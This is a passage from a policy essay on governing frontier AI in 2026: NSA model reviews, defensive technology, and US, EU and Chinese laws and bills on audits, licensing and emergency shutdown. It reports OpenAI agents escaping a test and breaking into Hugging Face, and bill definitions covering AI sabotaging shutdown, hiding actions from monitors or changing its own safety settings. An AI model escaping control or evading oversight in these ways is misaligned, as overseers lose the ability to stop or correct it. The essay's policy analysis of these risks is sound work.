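This isn't a clear example of voluntary cooperation, though. Companies that had watched the government force two Anthropic models offline in June would find it hard to refuse a request from an intelligence agency. VandeHei describes the NSA's checks on unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The reported request had no public legal basis, no known end date and no court to review it. It may leave the companies less free, in Pettit's sense, than a published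 order they could challenge.

The arrangement may also become compulsory. On 7 December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on this research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) said these could include security clearances for researchers and a rule giving the agency a first look at their findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused work. Companies and independent experts replied that such controls would hurt national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). A day later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

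One weakness of giving the NSA a first look is that the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it can gain from a flaw that stays unrepaired. It kept the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack to itself for years. A body whose only job is defence would have less reason to delay repairs.

### Making defence the easier side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants societies to deliberately speed up the development of protective technology. The essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls this "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. Buterin observes that freedom is easier to sustain where people are easy to defend. Mountains, for example, helped small Swiss communities govern themselves without a powerful protector. Where attacking is easy, people either need a strong ruler to protect them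 or become the victims of one.

Better defences move the whole frontier outward on Posner and Vermeule's security-liberty graph, allowing more security at the same level of liberty. An air filter that removes germs or a program without exploitable flaws makes people safer without restricting anyone's freedom. Buterin applies this idea to disease, physical infrastructure, computer security and false information, and prefers tools that don't require users to trust a central authority.

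Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann made a similar case in a 2017 paper on decentralised ways to reduce the risks of advanced technology. They argue that a central authority strong enough to prevent every disaster is itself a target. Anyone who captures or hacks it gains all its powers, and rivals who expect such an authority have a reason to attack before it is established. They treat trustworthy computer security as a condition for handling the other dangers.

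Their main technical proposal is to give each program only the access it needs. On an ordinary computer, a card game can usually read every file its user can read, so a flaw in the game endangers all of them. If the game can reach only its own window and its list of high scores, the same flaw is nearly harmless. The system that enforces these limits must be reliable, and they point to seL4, a small operating system core that researchers have mathematically proved to follow its specification. In a DARPA project, professional hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't break through seL4 to reach the flight controls.

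The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labour it takes. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof and its tools took some 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for 50 million lines, roughly the size of Windows, would take about 115,000 person-years. AI could change this part of defence more than any other, since models that can put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours should also be able to prove a good deal about programs. However, a proof covers only what its specification describes, so it won't stop an employee from giving a stranger a password.

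Buterin doesn't think defence will always be ready in time. In an update, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considers that superintelligence may be only a few years away and accepts that people might then have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protective work. He would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

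Large AI chips, though not consumer ones, would contain a component that needs weekly permission from three international bodies. The permission would apply to every chip or to none, so no official could use it to switch off one company or country and leave the others running. This removes much of the temptation to abuse it. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, applied to a single company.

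This is still emergency control, and it is drastic. It would also interrupt the AI that hospitals and software defenders use. Better algorithms would gradually undo its effect. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, they would offset even a 99% cut in about 31 months, although research would presumably slow with so few chips for experiments. The leading advocate of defence as an alternative to control therefore still keeps some control in reserve. Someone would also have to build the switch into the chips years before it was needed.

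### Where defence is weaker

Software makers can patch a billion machines overnight, but nobody can protect people from a new germ that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first countries approved a well-tested vaccine about eleven months later. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days. If an engineered germ doubled its cases every three days, one case could in principle become more than eight billion in those 100 days.

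Defences that work against any airborne germ are more useful than a perfect vaccine that comes late. If each infected person infects *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of the infections. For *R* = 3, cleaner air, masks and early detection together have to prevent more than two thirds of infections. For a germ as contagious as measles, with an *R* of about 15, they have to prevent more than 93%, which ordinary buildings probably couldn't achieve soon. Attackers could also release a germ in many places at once. Limits on who can get dangerous materials, and on AI models that help turn them into weapons, will be necessary for much longer in biology than in computing.

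Loss of control is a different problem, because the dangerous system may already be inside the defences. Companies are giving AI agents the access of trusted employees, and a bank's defences against strangers do little to stop a trusted employee. Secure software still helps, because an escaped agent has fewer places to go if other people's computers are hard to break into, and strict limits on each program's access would also restrict the AI. But a developer has to notice the problem and be willing to stop, and in June OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and continued. A system much more capable than its operators might find flaws that no earlier model had found, or might be running the defences itself.

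### Signs that defenders are keeping up

Defenders could measure their progress by running each new model on software they had already repaired with the previous one. This would be more useful than counting all the flaws that AI finds, since that number rises both when models improve and when software gets worse. If one model found 271 flaws in Firefox and its successors found 100 and then 20, the supply of flaws would be running out. If every model found hundreds more, a head start would help defenders for only a few months.

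Regulators and insurers could also publish how long patches take to reach hospitals, water companies and small businesses, alongside how long attackers take to exploit the same flaws. An average for all organisations would hide the worst cases, so they should report the slowest tenth separately. They could also track the share of important systems that have switched encryption and whether it is on course for 2030.

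The number of attempted attacks will probably rise whatever defenders do, so the damage per attempt is a better measure of how well defences work. Hospitals could record how many days of treatment they lose to attacks each year and how fast they recover. If those losses stayed flat while attacks multiplied, premise 3 would look much weaker for computer security.

Health agencies could release a harmless tracer in a few public buildings and measure how much of it the ventilation removes. They could also practise detecting a new germ in waste water. AI companies could stage AI escapes without warning their staff and record how long it takes someone to stop the test. OpenAI's first alarm came on 27 June, and the public learned of the break-in on 21 July.

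## Laws and proposals between inaction and emergency control

As of early December 2026, there are many options between inaction and emergency control, but most are still only proposals. California and the European Union have binding rules in force. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, only executive orders, voluntary commitments and a growing number of bills. Every bill now before Congress lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

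### Voluntary commitments

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked frontier developers to submit their models for federal review. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the review would happen up to 30 days before "trusted partners" got access. On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the same deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard for their first month.

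A company that breaks these promises doesn't violate any AI law, though it might be sued for deceiving its customers. Angering the White House is probably a bigger worry. The Brennan Center points out that the June order against Anthropic came before the government could have started the testing process in the new executive order. The administration has also reportedly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Companies therefore can't be sure what will happen if they decline a voluntary review, and nobody has published the criteria for failing one.

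### Reporting and independent checks

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains its main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and describe a new model's abilities and risks before releasing it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, but the state can't use the law to stop a release.

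The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report a similar break-in. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, didn't require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include. A good definition would cover both deception and loss of control that injures nobody. Reports of near misses are especially useful to regulators because they arrive before anyone is hurt.

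California's governor has signed two newer laws on independent checks of AI companies. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. State agencies still have to build the system, and the governor has ordered them to do it quickly, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

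Independent audits can fail if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and charging the companies a fee. The auditors also need to choose what they examine. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* rightly points out that a review isn't independent if the laboratory selects the evidence.

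New York and Illinois have similar transparency statutes, and Congress might override all of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would block state laws on model development for three years. But federal attitudes toward state laws have changed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, whereas none of the three main bills of early December would override stronger state laws.

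### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and that this duty depends heavily on how officials define a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

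Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

This procedure would be much too slow for an AI system that is copying itself onto other computers. It is better suited to a company that keeps ignoring a known danger. Still, it allows officials to take a model off the market without an emergency decree. The grounds are in a published law, and the official who acts on them has to defend the decision.

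### Approval before release

China already requires something close to a licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The criteria include political content, and a national standard lists incitement to subvert state power among the risks that companies must test for. A government can therefore turn a licensing system into a censorship system by adding opinions to the list of dangers, without changing the procedures.

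American proposals concentrate on catastrophic harm. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it never became law. The newest bills are stronger. Hashim and colleagues describe three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
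- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff.

Testing before internal use is an improvement, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had never been publicly released. The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated research. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a given capability will need about a fifteenth as much compute by then, so any compute threshold in the act could be badly out of date before the first inspection.

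Two proposals from outside Congress would restrict AI, though neither is law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of 4 December, would require independent tests and ban the most dangerous systems. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that, three days later, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

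A less visible choice is what to do when the evaluator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory federal tests before release. The evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. That prevents officials from stopping a model by delaying its tests, but an understaffed agency would provide almost no protection. The institute also notes that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run the tests itself instead of waiting for a new industry of private assessors. A sensible compromise might let officials extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, and then require them to justify any further delay in court.

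### How the shutdown proposals would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a simple off switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, the week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It is still a bill, which PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed as in committee. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

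The bill would make these companies maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a "covered incident". A company that disobeys could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 12% of daily revenue for a company that earns $60 billion a year.

A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or an attempt by the system to hide its actions from its monitors. "Loss of control" also counts, and the bill defines it very broadly as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. A model changing one of its own safety settings without permission would qualify. The secretary's response must be proportionate, but an order has no end date, and each year the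 secretary can redefine which companies and systems the law covers.

The bill might not cover the incident that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left the controlled environment. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that the company hasn't yet offered to anyone.

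By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The term means a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a quick hearing.

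Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government less power. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

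The Senate draft is the vaguest. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a duty to design against catastrophic risks and a power to block unsafe models. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests.

In the table, "open" means that the announcement or press account of a proposal doesn't settle the point.

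| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Permitted orders | Duration | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, July) | A covered incident has happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Restrict, suspend or shut down | No limit | After the order |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | After the order |
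| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California report, November) | "An emergency", otherwise open | The state, office open | Immediate shutdown, plus a separate cap on self-improvement | Open | Open |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November; draft, December) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Halt a model or block its release | Open | "Due process", details open |
| Senate draft (reported in September) | A model "judged unsafe", otherwise open | Open | Block release | Open | Company could sue |
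| Anthropic's draft (reported in October) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend release or use | Open | Before the order |

The California report may change before anyone enacts it. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor has promised to work on it with the legislature. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power, by contrast, would start almost immediately after Congress passed the act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls this authority "targeted" but doesn't specify the evidence an official would need to use it.

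The two drafts with the highest thresholds might be useless until very late. Nobody could have shown that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were about to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A law can solve this by allowing modest orders at a low threshold and reserving full shutdowns for catastrophic danger. A modest order could be a three-day pause of one test after an escape.

Critics of Anthropic's draft also object that it would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic responded that it would revise the draft. The company has an obvious interest in a weak law, but the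 July FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. I think such a clause is worth having if the authorised procedure is fast. Without one, an official who dislikes the procedure's safeguards can use export law instead, as the government did in June.

### Whether a judge should decide first

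Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has to obey an order before it can challenge it. The company then has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A weak company could lose most of its customers before anyone outside the department looked at the evidence, and an official who wanted to punish a critic would need only a plausible incident to justify an order.

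Defenders reply that some emergencies leave no time for a hearing. If a rogue system doubled its number of copies every hour, one copy would become about 4,000 during a 12-hour wait. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of argument. In 1908 it allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food without a prior hearing, and in 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. But the mining law required the government to respond within five days to a request for temporary relief, and a closure order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing.

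Some invented numbers show why the speed of the later review matters. Suppose that asking a judge first takes six hours and adds $300 million in damage during a real emergency, and that a mistaken shutdown costs $100 million a day. If the order comes first and a judge reviews it three days later, each mistake costs $300 million, so acting first is better if fewer than half of the orders are mistakes. If the review takes 60 days, each mistake costs $6 billion, and acting first is better only if fewer than about 5% are mistakes.

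The law could also copy the rule for secret surveillance. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can begin spying on a suspected foreign agent without a warrant but must apply to a judge within seven days. Similarly, an AI shutdown could lapse automatically unless the government went to court within, say, three days. The government could still act almost as quickly as it could without this rule.

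The dispute also matters less than it seems for a simpler reason. A company can switch off its own model without waiting for an order, and most would if it were obviously out of control. An order helps only when the company is unaware of the danger or disagrees about it. If the company has lost the ability to stop the system, an order doesn't help either, which is a good argument for the first half of the Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes an advocate who observes that no current law guarantees that the companies can shut down their most powerful models.

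### What the US Constitution allows

Congress can license dangerous businesses, as it does with nuclear power plants. A licence to run a large AI service would probably be constitutional too. But AI developers also publish things, and the First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak.

The most relevant case began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government said he needed a licence. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no effective court review. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear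 the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's view never became binding. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but accepted that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

Whether a model's parameters are speech is still unsettled. People read source code to learn ideas, but nobody reads a trillion numbers that way, so parameters seem more like a machine. Researchers do study them, though, and publishing them is one way to share scientific results. A ban on publishing an open-weight model would therefore be much easier to challenge than a rule on selling access to a closed one.

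In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing speech. The censor has to go to court promptly, prove that the film isn't protected, and keep any ban before the ruling short. A law that gave AI developers the same protection would have a better chance in court and would pass more of the tests for emergency powers.

Even a disclosure law can face a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits the government's power to make companies express opinions. In 2024, an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The same limit could affect the July FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls "a visibility bill at heart". Mandatory reports of test results and accidents are probably safer from legal challenge than mandatory essays on what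 risk a company considers acceptable, because they are closer to plain facts.

The executive order on classified information limits what research officials can classify. They can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they can't classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. The NSA could require secrecy from a company as a condition of a contract. To require clearances and a first look at the work of a company that refused those terms, it would probably need a new statute or a very broad reading of export law.

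Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979, the government used the act to get an injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after six months because someone else had published similar material. A similar law for AI research would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because thousands of people could rediscover an algorithm. A 1951 patent law is milder. It lets the government forbid an inventor to publish, but the government has to review the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation.

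### Planning for an AI emergency

A government can prepare for an emergency without giving itself new powers. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 proposal for the US federal government, Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock examined how well the government could detect, prevent and respond to threats in three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. Officials already do similar work for pandemics and terrorism. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House took up a small part of this kind of preparation by telling agencies to include AI in their guides for responding to cyber incidents.

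Another American proposal from 2024 shows how easily preparation can turn into control. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a law, which thezvi examines in detail in *RTFB*. Besides protecting whistleblowers, the law would have introduced hardware monitoring, criminal penalties and emergency powers for the administration to deal with imminent threats.

China included AI security in its national emergency plan of February 2025. The plan places AI in the same system as earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks, in which officials monitor risks, issue warnings and decide in advance who responds. It mentions AI only briefly and doesn't create a power to shut it down, which the Chinese state hardly needs because it already has very wide authority over its companies. The plan is good evidence that China takes the danger seriously, but weak evidence about how to prepare for it while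 preserving freedom.

Drills are the cheapest part of such a plan. A drill before June would probably have shown that Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, and officials could then have written a narrower order. Another might have shown which hospitals would be in trouble if a model went offline. The Kill Switch Act calls for officials to consider this problem and solutions such as moving users to an older model or a backup system.

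### Which measures cost little freedom

Accident reports, whistleblower protections, tested off switches and regular drills restrict almost nobody. They won't stop a determined attacker, but they make it more likely that someone notices a danger while a small response is still enough. I would add independent audits, provided companies can't choose a lenient auditor. Most of the political effort should go into making these rules cover near misses and unreleased models, where present laws are weakest.

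Requiring approval before release has greater drawbacks. It delays useful products, favours companies that can afford lawyers, and gives officials leverage over a developer that has annoyed them. It could also remove much more risk than a reporting law, because it is the only one of these measures that can routinely stop a dangerous model before the public gets it. Whether it remains a limited rule depends on the criteria. If they are a short list of catastrophic dangers, with published tests and a right to go to court, the rule leaves most research and nearly all speech alone. If officials can refuse a licence because a model is "unsafe" without defining the term, companies will start asking what the government wants the model to say.

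Of the shutdown proposals described in reasonable detail, the July FRONTIER Act is the closest to a limited standing rule, but it has no compensation for a mistaken order, and its threshold is probably too high for a first response to an escape. The Kill Switch Act's order, as written, is emergency control, because one official could issue it under a very broad definition of loss of control and leave it in place indefinitely. Congress could fix most of this by adding two sentences, one ending an order after two weeks unless a judge extended it and another limiting the definition to serious cases. California's proposed power could become either a limited standing rule or emergency control, depending on how legislators define its trigger.

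The voluntary federal review gives companies no published order to challenge, even though it looks like the mildest of these arrangements. The same was true of the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research. A licence law with a deadline and judicial review may leave companies that now object to licensing freer than they are today.
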